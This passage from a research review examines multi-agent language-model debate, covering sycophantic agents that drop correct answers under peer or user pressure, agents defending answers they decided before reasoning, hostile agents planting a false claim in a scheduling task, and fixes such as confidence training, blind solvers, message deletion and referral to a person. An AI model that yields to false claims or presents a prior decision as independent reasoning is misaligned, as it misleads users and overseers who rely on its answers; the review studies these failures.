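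Three agents can lose this much independence without losing much accuracy, because a majority vote of three is only slightly more accurate than a single agent. Suppose agents choose between two answers and are each right 60% of the time. If they err independently, a majority vote of three is right 65% of the time and a majority vote of nine 73%. If debate makes them all vote alike without changing their individual accuracy, the three lose 5 points and the nine lose 13. This may be one reason debate did worse among the ten agents in *The Cost of Consensus*, though the models and questions also differ.

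### What agents take from one another's reasons

Batra and colleagues also measured the effects of answers and reasoning more directly, by separating them within messages. For agents that disagreed with a peer after round 0, they measured how each part of the peers' messages changed the odds of a disagreeing peer's answer relative to the agent's own. For Qwen3.5-9B, answers alone typically multiplied these odds by 1.8, while reasoning with its final-answer line removed multiplied them by 3.7. Reasoning also had the larger effect in Gemma.

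A worked solution usually gives away the answer even without its last line, so the larger factor isn't the effect of argument alone. The factor also measures the pull towards a peer whether that peer is right or wrong. This fits the finding by Hao and colleagues that reasons made GPT-4o more likely to change its answer but no better at choosing when to.

An agent in a reasoning channel may decide on its answer before it writes its reasons. Batra and colleagues made agents answer after reading their peers' responses but before writing anything. Among Qwen agents that went on to change their answer, 65% already gave the new one at that point, compared with 22% of those that changed it without seeing peers. The figures were 52% and 35% for Llama, and 49% and 13% for Gemma. An agent could still check its new answer as it writes. But if it only defends a decision it has already made, its peers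 will read that defence in the next round as if it were independent reasoning.

In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) restricted what Llama 3 8B agents could share while answering StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Accuracy averaged 58.3% in the ordinary discussion, where one agent proposes an answer and the others respond in turn. It fell to 51.9% when agents could share their reasoning but not their conclusions. When agents first answered independently and then saw only one another's solutions from the previous round, accuracy rose to 65.7%.

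Sharing answers appeared to help more than sharing reasoning, but the last version also changed how the discussion began. Independent first answers raised accuracy by 3.3 points even when an ordinary discussion followed. The last version also worked only with voting, whereas the other averages include groups that decided by consensus. It is unclear how much reasoning the "solutions" contained, because elsewhere the paper describes agents receiving each other's responses. The result is a good reason to collect independent answers before any discussion, but a weaker reason to withhold reasoning afterwards.

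Kaesberg and colleagues also asked agents to review a group's final answer and replace it if they disagreed. Agents challenged the answer less often when they could read the discussion behind it, especially on StrategyQA. Reading the discussion didn't make their replacements better. They may have taken the transcript as evidence that others had already checked the answer.

### Agreeable debaters and judges

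If agents drop right answers because they are too agreeable, making them more stubborn should help. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) tested this with larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. Two or three agents debated for five rounds, and in some trials a separate judge then chose one of their answers.

They report how often a disagreement "collapsed", meaning that at least one agent started out right but the group didn't end up unanimously right. Without a judge, this happened in 55% to 86% of disagreements between two agents and 27% to 52% of disagreements among three. The measure is strict, since a debate counts as collapsed even if two of three agents finish with the right answer.

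At best, pairs of agents matched the accuracy of the stronger agent alone to within a fraction of a point, and they sometimes did worse. Groups of three did better than a single agent on MMLU-Pro, where three copies of Qwen scored 72.1%, compared with 66.5% for one. On CommonsenseQA, they stayed within a point of a single agent. Yao and colleagues didn't compare the groups with a vote over first answers, so the gain on MMLU-Pro could come from having three votes rather than from the debate.

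They also had GPT-5-mini rate how sycophantic each agent's replies were. On CommonsenseQA, these ratings correlated strongly (0.90) with how often agents abandoned right answers. But they instructed GPT-5-mini to look for agents that had changed their responses to match others. This includes agents that give up a right answer for a peer's, so part of the correlation arises because both measures count the same behavior.

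Setting agents' agreeableness directly is a better test. Yao and colleagues wrote eight instructions, ranging from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently to a "peacemaker" that puts harmony first. In pairs of Qwen agents on CommonsenseQA, accuracy was lowest, at 82.0%, when both were peacemakers. The best of 45 combinations scored 83.9%, barely more than the 83.6% for agents with no such instruction. Personality mattered more when a Qwen agent debated a Llama agent on MMLU-Pro, where the best combination beat the worst by 5.9 points.

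Yao and colleagues recommend combining agreeable and stubborn agents. The evidence for this is thin, because they picked the best combinations after seeing the results, and the best combination for the mixed pair on CommonsenseQA was two troublemakers. There is better evidence that very agreeable agents do badly. But in some pairs, ordinary agents were already close to the best setting, so being too agreeable can't be the main thing limiting their performance there.

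Judges helped pairs of debaters most. On MMLU-Pro, a judge raised the accuracy of two Qwen agents from 66.6% to 71.1%, and that of a mixed pair from 65.8% to 72.3%. Two agents that still disagree have no majority, so a judge breaks the tie. With three debaters, a judge added less than two points. Making the judge more or less agreeable hardly changed accuracy. The prompt required the judge to pick one of the debaters' answers, so even an independent judge couldn't have corrected a group that had unanimously accepted a false claim.

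### The kind of question

Kaesberg and colleagues suggest matching the way a group decides to the task. In their voting groups, agents discuss for three turns and then vote on the proposed solutions. In their consensus groups, the discussion ends once enough agents agree with the current proposal. With Llama 3 8B, voting did better by an average of 13.2 points on three tests of reasoning, and consensus by 2.8 points on three tests of knowledge. The larger Llama 3 70B changes the picture:

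| | 8B: voting | 8B: consensus | 70B: voting | 70B: consensus | 70B: one agent, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 | 75.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 | 60.8 |
| GPQA (knowledge) | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 | 45.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reasoning) | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 | 68.0 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 78.2 |
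| MuSR (reasoning) | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 | 66.8 |

(The figures are percentages of right answers, except on SQuAD 2.0, where the score measures overlap with the reference answer. The voting averages leave out approval voting, in which agents often approved everything and failed to decide.)

Two-thirds of voting's advantage on the reasoning tests came from MuSR, a set of murder mysteries. The MuSR advantage disappeared with the larger model, apparently because the smaller one had failed to follow the instructions in the consensus groups. The remaining large difference is on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. With the 8B model, voting was better when the passage contained an answer, and consensus was better when it didn't.

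The decision rule also changed how long agents talked. Voting groups averaged 3.4 rounds and consensus groups 1.4, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of more discussion. With the 70B model, a single agent reasoning step by step beat the average of both kinds of group on four of the six tests. "Voting for reasoning, consensus for knowledge" is therefore a weak guide for designers.

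#### Arguments that an agent can check

A better explanation may be that tasks differ in whether a reader can tell a good argument from a bad one. One CommonsenseQA question that Wynn and colleagues print asks what a product that doesn't last has a reputation of doing, with options including "wearing out", "falling apart" and "disintegrating". An agent can make a plausible case for several of them, and no calculation can show which is right. In a mathematics problem, a peer can redo each step. This difference fits their finding that debate always hurt on CommonsenseQA but more often helped than hurt on school mathematics.

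Answers to logic puzzles are even easier to check. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) is a controlled study that uses puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. In a puzzle with no spies, suppose A says of himself and B, "We are both knaves." A can't be a knight, because the statement would then be false. A is therefore a knave, the statement is a lie, and B must be a knight. Any agent can test a proposed answer against the statements in this way. The study found that the agents' own reasoning ability and the diversity of the group mattered most to success, while the order of speaking and whether confidence was visible mattered little. Pressure from a majority still discouraged agents from correcting errors.

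Agents don't benefit from a question being checkable if they can't check it themselves. In *The Cost of Consensus*, debate did the most harm relative to self-correction in college physics, where Qwen scored 12.5 points lower and Llama 20.8 points lower. The percentages imply only about 16 physics questions, so the exact sizes of these differences mean little. Physics solutions have steps to verify, but a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters may accept a confident wrong derivation as readily as a correct one. The effect of debate probably depends on whether these particular agents can spot mistakes on the question, which they may be unable to do on a difficult one even if an expert could easily verify the answer.

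Applied tasks have given mixed results too. When agents had to decide whether events predicted in prediction-market questions had happened, deliberation left GPT-4o with ten fewer right answers and DeepSeek with six more. In POIROT, agents look for the faulty component in a multi-agent system. Sharing their suspicions made them agree more but did not correct their errors. Unless agents share the evidence behind their suspicions, their peers can only count how many others suspect the same component.

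### When each agent holds part of the evidence

In nearly all of these tests, every agent has the same question and material. An independent vote is then hard to beat, because each agent could in principle find the answer alone. It is easier to beat when the facts are split between the agents.

In a simplified version of the hiring task that Mansuri and colleagues used, five agents all read three points in favour of Ann and one in favour of Ben. Each also has a private note with a different point in favour of Ben. Altogether there are six points for Ben and three for Ann, but each agent sees only two of Ben's, so if they just count the points they see, all five vote for Ann.

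Adding more voters of the same kind won't fix this, and polling the agents for their answers makes it worse, because each agent learns that four others also prefer Ann. But if just two agents share their notes, the other three each know of four points for Ben and three for Ann, so they form a majority for Ben. The two that shared become undecided, because each knows of three points on either side.

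Here the agents need facts from their peers more than arguments. Bare answers could carry some of this information if they included a degree of confidence. An agent's narrow preference for Ann might suggest that it knows something in Ben's favour, but only a shared note would show its peers whether its reason was new to them or one they had already counted.

Discussion doesn't guarantee that the group will use what its best-informed member knows. Batra and colleagues cite *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that teams may fail to give known experts enough weight. Private facts also bring back the problem of checking, because a peer can't verify a note that only one agent has seen the way it can redo a sum.

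A wrong user can create the same difficulty when only one agent can refute the claim. Suppose the user says the coat costs £100, and this time the agents don't know how the price changed. One agent can see the shop's current price list, which gives the coat's price as £96. The others have no reason to doubt the user, so in an answer-only channel that agent is the only dissenter. In a reasoning channel, it can quote the list, but the others must then choose between two statements they can't check, unless the system also lets them open the list.

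## Trials of changes to the discussion protocol

Kasprova and colleagues tested their sycophancy labels on groups of agents whose user was wrong. Most trials of other changes to group discussion do not include such a user. They show whether a change helps agents cope with one another's errors, so readers have to infer how well it would work when every agent has read the same false claim.

### Stating confidence along with the answer

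Sharing confidence scores could in theory help, since a score gives peers more information than a bare vote and is much shorter than an argument. In Choi and colleagues' urn model, every answer has the same weight and debate leaves expected accuracy unchanged. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, instead weight each answer by the agent's stated confidence. They prove that this raises the expected belief in the right answer if confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones.

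In a hypothetical group of five agents, each is 70% likely to be right and has the same starting weights of 7 and 3 as before. Right answers come with a confidence of 0.8 and wrong ones with 0.6. After one exchange, the expected belief in the right answer is about 71.5%. If a persuasive user makes the misled agents more confident than the others, with 0.8 for wrong answers and 0.6 for right ones, the expected belief falls to about 68.5%.

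Untrained models barely meet the proof's condition. In *The Cost of Consensus*, between 78.5% and 95.6% of all confidence scores were the maximum of 100, depending on the model. Qwen2.5-7B agents that were right were only 1.6 points more confident than those that were wrong. Ministral's confidence averaged 98.1 in the mathematics debates where it was right only 14.4% of the time. The prompt in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) told debaters to "pay special attention" to one another's scores, which can't help much if nearly every score is 100.

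Agents may also give confident peers too much credit. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect, and both tended to be more easily persuaded by more confident arguments. It is unclear whether they responded to the confidence figure itself or whether the more confident arguments were better. Debate still corrected 577 cases in which the first speaker had been wrong with a confidence above 90%.

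#### Training agents to state and use confidence

Zhu and colleagues therefore trained their agents using two rewards. Each agent rates its confidence from 0 to 10, and the training converts this rating to a probability *w*. The first reward is proportional to log *w* if the agent's answer is right and log(1 − *w*) if it is wrong. An agent with a 60% chance of being right scores best on average by saying 60%, because the penalty for a confident mistake is so large. The second reward, for answering correctly after reading the peers' answers and scores, teaches agents to use them.

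Five copies of one model debated for five rounds. Some groups also began with more varied answers, which the researchers obtained by drawing ten first answers and keeping five that covered as many different options as possible. These are average accuracies over the six benchmarks, calculated from the published results:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Vote over five first answers | 74.3% | 68.5% |
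| Plain debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Debate, varied start | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Varied start, trained without confidence | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Trained with confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Varied start, trained with confidence | 76.0% | 70.8% |

The fairest test of confidence compares the two trained groups that had a varied start. Confidence added about 2 points for Qwen and 1 for Llama. Without a varied start, training with confidence beat the plain vote by 1.2 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama. Llama gained most on the two benchmarks kept out of training, so it had learned more than the quirks of particular tests.

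Zhu and colleagues describe their methods as consistently better than the vote, but there are exceptions. Llama's score on one commonsense benchmark fell slightly with confidence training, and a varied start by itself lowered both models' scores on MMLU. The vote also used untrained agents and five replies per question, while the debates used 25. The main results don't include a confidence-weighted vote among the trained agents without discussion, so they don't show how much of the gain depends on discussion.

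With a varied start, at least one agent began with the right answer on 91% of questions for Qwen, up from 79%, and on 90% for Llama, up from 74%. Final accuracy rose much less, by about 5 points for Qwen and 3 for Llama over plain debate, so the agents often didn't choose the right answer even when one of them had started with it.

This change might help more when the user is wrong. Suppose eight of ten first answers about the coat are £100, one is £96 and one is £104. Five answers drawn at random would miss £96 half the time, while five chosen for variety would always include it. The agents would still have to recognise that £96 is right.

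### Solving the question without seeing the candidates

Another approach is to add new agents that are told nothing about the existing answers. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (Shen and Yao, 2026) does this only when a model's answer seems to have changed during its reasoning. A small model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, reasons through the question. If its confidence gets high enough partway through, the system records its answer at that point and later compares it with the final one. If the two match, the system returns that answer.

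When the two candidates differ, three other models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini) each solve the question without seeing the candidates, any reasoning or each other's answers. If at least two agree on a third answer, the system returns it. Otherwise, it returns whichever candidate more of them support. Suppose the small model had £96 partway through its reasoning and £100 at the end. If the three models answer £96, £96 and £104, the system returns £96.

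The small model disagreed with itself on about 17% of questions. Shen and Yao compared their method with two others that use the same four models on every question. In one, the models read each other's responses, revise once and vote. In the other, they answer separately and the small model then judges between them. The averages below cover seven benchmarks, and the token figures are multiples of what the small model uses alone:

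| | Qwen3-4B: accuracy | Qwen3-4B: tokens | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | Qwen3-8B: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 70.77% | 1.00 | 72.50% | 1.00 |
| Exchange, then vote | 72.56% | 3.80 | 73.99% | 3.73 |
| Separate answers, then a judge | 71.45% | 3.25 | 72.93% | 3.21 |
| Blind solvers on disagreement | 73.82% | 2.68 | 74.95% | 2.62 |

Blind solving beat exchange by an average of 1.26 points with Qwen3-4B and 0.96 with Qwen3-8B, and used about 30% fewer tokens. Much of the score advantage comes from MuSiQue, a benchmark that requires combining several facts, where blind solving led by 4.7 and 6.0 points. On the other six benchmarks, its average lead was 0.7 and 0.1 points. The comparison doesn't include a simple vote over the four models' first answers, so it's unclear whether exchange made those answers worse or the new method combined them better.

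Shen and Yao also tested whether the outside models could pick the right answer by reading the reasoning. With Qwen3-8B as the small model, they showed the same three models both candidates with the full reasoning behind each, in balanced order and without saying which came later. The three models chose the later answer in over 90% of cases. When only the earlier answer was right, they picked it 5.6% of the time on the MuSR mysteries and 26.7% on MMLU-Pro. Summaries of roughly equal length weakened the preference for the later answer, so the models seem to have favoured the longer reasoning. But with the summaries, they chose the right answer only slightly more often overall on the mysteries, and less often on MMLU-Pro.

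Replacing the usual mix of blind solvers with three more copies of Qwen3-8B cut accuracy on the disputed questions from 54% to 19% on one multi-fact benchmark and from 55% to 25% on MuSiQue. Shen and Yao attribute the drop to errors that copies of a model share. But the usual solvers include models much larger than Qwen3-8B, so part of the drop must reflect ability. Testing a panel of different models of about the same size as Qwen3-8B would separate the effect of shared errors from that of ability.

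If the user's wrong claim persuades the small model from the outset, the model's early and final answers will both be £100, so the system will detect no disagreement and won't call on the blind solvers. Even without a user, when Qwen3-8B's immediate answer was wrong, it gave the same wrong answer after full reasoning in 26% to 62% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

### Hiding the user's view from some agents

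The blind solvers don't see one another's answers, but they all see the user's claim if it is part of the question. An obvious extension is to remove the claim from the question for some of them. There seems to be no published trial of this in a group, so the case for it is theoretical.

In the earlier example of seven voters, a user's false claim cut each agent's accuracy from 80% to 30%, and the majority's to about 13%. If four of the agents don't see the claim and keep their usual 80% accuracy, the majority is right about 71% of the time, assuming that errors are otherwise independent and nobody exchanges answers. If none of the seven see it, the majority is right 97% of the time.

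Hiding the user's claim from every agent therefore looks best when the user is wrong, but users are often right and may know things that the agents don't. Showing the claim to some agents preserves that knowledge. It also makes the claim's influence easier to detect, because if those agents give one answer and the rest give another, the claim probably caused the difference. The agents that hadn't seen the claim would need to vote before joining any discussion, since a peer's answer or rationale could pass the claim on to them.

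The closest experiment tested single models rather than groups. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) pairs each training question with a version in which the user says they prefer a wrong answer, and trains the model to respond to that version as it did to the plain question. Hiding the user's preference from the model would have the same effect without training, but only if the system can separate the preference from the question. This is easy when the user adds "I think it's £100" and harder when the wrong answer is part of the question, as when the user asks why the coat still costs £100.

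### Deleting repeated false messages and asking again

Once a false answer has spread, deleting one message may not change an agent's answer. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) presents a method for finding the group of messages that keeps the answer in place. The method measures an agent's support for an answer by comparing the answer's probability with that of an alternative. A message's necessity is how much support falls when only that message is removed, and its sufficiency is how much support rises when it is the only message present.

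Suppose three peers have each told an agent that the coat costs £100, and any one of those messages would be enough to persuade it. Removing one would leave the agent persuaded by the other two, so a search for the single most influential message would miss the problem. Chidichimo's method instead shortlists messages, tests combinations of up to eight, and selects the smallest set whose removal takes away at least 70% of the support the messages had added.

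One test used a meeting-scheduling task in which hostile agents falsely claimed that a participant was travelling all week. Chidichimo selected 220 cases in which another agent had accepted the claim and the messages measurably supported it, then put the question to the same agent again:

| Messages the agent saw | False answers |
|---|---|
| All of them | 58% |
| All but the most necessary one | 50% |
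| All but a random set of the same size as the method's | 41% |
| All but the set the method chose | 2% |

Correct answers rose from 18% with the full conversation to 80% with the chosen messages removed. All 220 agents had previously accepted the claim, but when asked again with nothing removed, they repeated it only 58% of the time. The baseline for repeating the claim is therefore 58%, not 100%.

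The elaborate search deleted about half the conversation, an average of 8.2 messages out of 16.8. It wasn't essential, because ranking messages by their individual scores and deleting the same number left 4% of answers false. When asked for the smallest effective removal, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, two recent frontier models, left 4% and 3% of answers false after deleting about seven messages.

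A larger problem is that the method weakens any answer it is applied to, true or false. Chidichimo also applied it to recorded games of Among Us, in which players try to identify hidden impostors. Removing the supporting information cut votes against selected innocent players from 89% to 39%, but many agents then voted against a different innocent player. It also cut correct votes against impostors from 92% to 54%. The operator therefore has to know beforehand which answer is false, and would then have little need to ask the agents.

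The hostile claims also came from other agents, whose messages the system could delete, but a wrong user's claim is in the prompt, which the method treats as fixed. Even if the system deleted every agent's repetition of £100, the figure would remain in the user's message, unless the operator made that removable too.

### What resistance to pressure can cost

An alternative to editing the discussion is to train the agents to be harder to sway. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested what else this training changes. They used four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and four question sets covering common misconceptions, obscure facts, fact-checking and arithmetic.

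Each model first answered alone. If it was right, a simulated user suggested a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?" If it was wrong, it received a note with evidence for the right answer. This let Ma and colleagues measure separately how often a model dropped a right answer for no good reason and how often it accepted a valid correction. Before training, the two Llama models dropped right answers more than 70% of the time on average, Gemma-3-4B 50% and Qwen3-8B 17%. The models accepted valid corrections 54% to 64% of the time, and less often when the user presented the same evidence as a personal opinion.

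The researchers then trained the models on pairs of better and worse replies. They trained some versions only to keep right answers under pressure, some only to accept evidence, and some to do both. Training against pressure reduced yielding in 12 of 16 combinations of model and question set, but in nine of those 12 it also made the model less likely to accept corrections. The worst result was for Llama-3.1-8B on fact-checking, where yielding fell by 33 points and acceptance of a corrective note fell by 54.

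Some of the nine trade-offs are slight. In one, the model accepted corrections 5 points more often from a reference note and 1 point less often from a user. Llama-3.1-8B avoided the trade-off on questions about obscure facts, where it improved on both measures. But training on both aims together failed to improve both in seven of the 16 combinations. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components contribute to both behaviours, which may explain why it is hard to change only one.

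Prompts have a similar weakness. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that asking models to reflect before revising made them less willing to change their answers at all. Similarly, the instruction that Hao and colleagues gave to their high-risk agents suppressed both good and bad influence. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* also found that step-by-step reasoning reduced harmful changes only when all the peers were wrong. Halving both corrective and harmful changes would only slow a discussion down, so a group that a user has already misled would take longer to recover.

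How much an agent may write also affects this balance. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), even a challenge with no information can help a model correct itself if it has room to reason before answering. Interventions against sycophancy can also suppress this self-correction, and how much they do so depends on the permitted length of the reply. Results from one-word verdicts may therefore not carry over to agents that can work through a problem, or vice versa.

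Larger recent models resist bad objections better to begin with. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a student submits correct work on an engineering problem and then insists that it is wrong. GPT-6 Astra still confirmed the work in 96.5% of cases and Claude Fable 5.1 in 92.5%. Across all the proprietary models, however, the models rejected correct work 12.4% of the time on problems they could solve. These figures measure only resistance to bad objections, not acceptance of good ones, which fell in the experiment by Ma and colleagues. That experiment is also limited, because its evidence always supported the right answer. Agents in a debate also receive convincing arguments for wrong answers, and training them to accept evidence might make them easier to mislead.

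### Handing doubtful answers to a person

*One Axis, No Brake* (2026) argues that no filter applied after agents revise their answers can separate good revisions from bad ones, because doing so amounts to knowing which answer is right. A system can still notice that a question is doubtful and pass it to a person. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, do this with a method they call conformal social choice. It replaces the group's single answer with a set of plausible ones, and works as follows:

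1. Three different models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B) debate a multiple-choice question for four rounds, counting round 0. In every round, each gives a probability for every option, and from round 1 it also sees a summary of the others' reasoning and probabilities.
2. The system averages the three probabilities for each option.
3. Beforehand, it has run the same debate on questions with known answers. For each of these, it records a score of 1 minus the average probability given to the right answer. It then finds a cut-off, *q*, high enough to cover about 95% of the scores. With 99 such questions, *q* is the 95th smallest score.
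4. On a new question, it keeps every option with an average probability of at least 1 − *q*. If one option remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, a person chooses among them, and if none does, a person reviews the whole question.

Suppose the three agents all end up favouring £100 for the coat, with probabilities of 60%, 85% and 95%, and give £96 probabilities of 35%, 10% and 3%. The averages are 80% for £100 and 16% for £96, which leaves 4% for £104. If *q* is 0.9, an option stays in the set only if its average is at least 10%, so £100 and £96 both stay. The system therefore refers the decision to a person, whereas a majority vote would return £100.

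The method guarantees that the set contains the right answer at least 95% of the time on average, if new questions resemble the ones used to set the cut-off. The guarantee holds however badly the agents judge their own confidence, although poor judgement makes the sets larger. It applies to a round fixed in advance, but not to a system that stops as soon as one option remains. It also doesn't mean that 95% of single-answer sets are right.

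Wang and colleagues tested it on 4,158 MMLU-Pro questions in eight subjects. The agents disagreed at first on 1,963 of them, and 469 of those (23.9%) ended in a wrong consensus. The researchers blame social reinforcement, but they had no control in which agents reconsidered alone, so some of the agents might have reached the same wrong answers anyway. Including questions on which the agents had agreed from the start, 586 ended in a wrong consensus. The next table shows how often the final set contained more than one option:

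| Subject | Disputed questions that ended in wrong consensus | Wrong consensuses flagged | Right consensuses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 34.8% | 97.5% | 95.9% |
| Engineering | 24.0% | 88.0% | 41.1% |
| Physics | 16.0% | 70.7% | 8.4% |
| Mathematics | 12.1% | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| All eight subjects | 23.9% | 81.9% | 31.9% |

Overall, about 15% of the unanimous answers were wrong, compared with about 4% of those the method didn't flag. But the method also flagged almost a third of the right answers, which a person would then have to check. In law, it flagged nearly everything, so it did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. In mathematics, it missed most of the wrong consensuses because the agents were right so often that single-answer sets already came close to the 95% target.

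A much simpler rule, which sent a question to a person whenever the top option's average probability was below 95%, did about as well. It caught 79.4% of the wrong consensuses and flagged only 26.8% of the right ones. The conformal method adds its guarantee and a shortlist for the person to consider. The shortlist is of little use when the only verdicts are "correct" and "incorrect", since keeping both rules nothing out. Both methods need 12 model calls per question, and the conformal method also needs questions with known answers.

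If the calibration questions contain no false claims from users, the guarantee doesn't apply to questions that contain them. Including such claims at a realistic rate would restore the guarantee, but only as an average over all questions. If users make a false claim on 5% of questions, the sets could leave out the right answer on every one of those questions and still meet the 95% target. To get a guarantee for those questions, a designer would have to calibrate them separately, and would need a way to recognise them before knowing the right answer.
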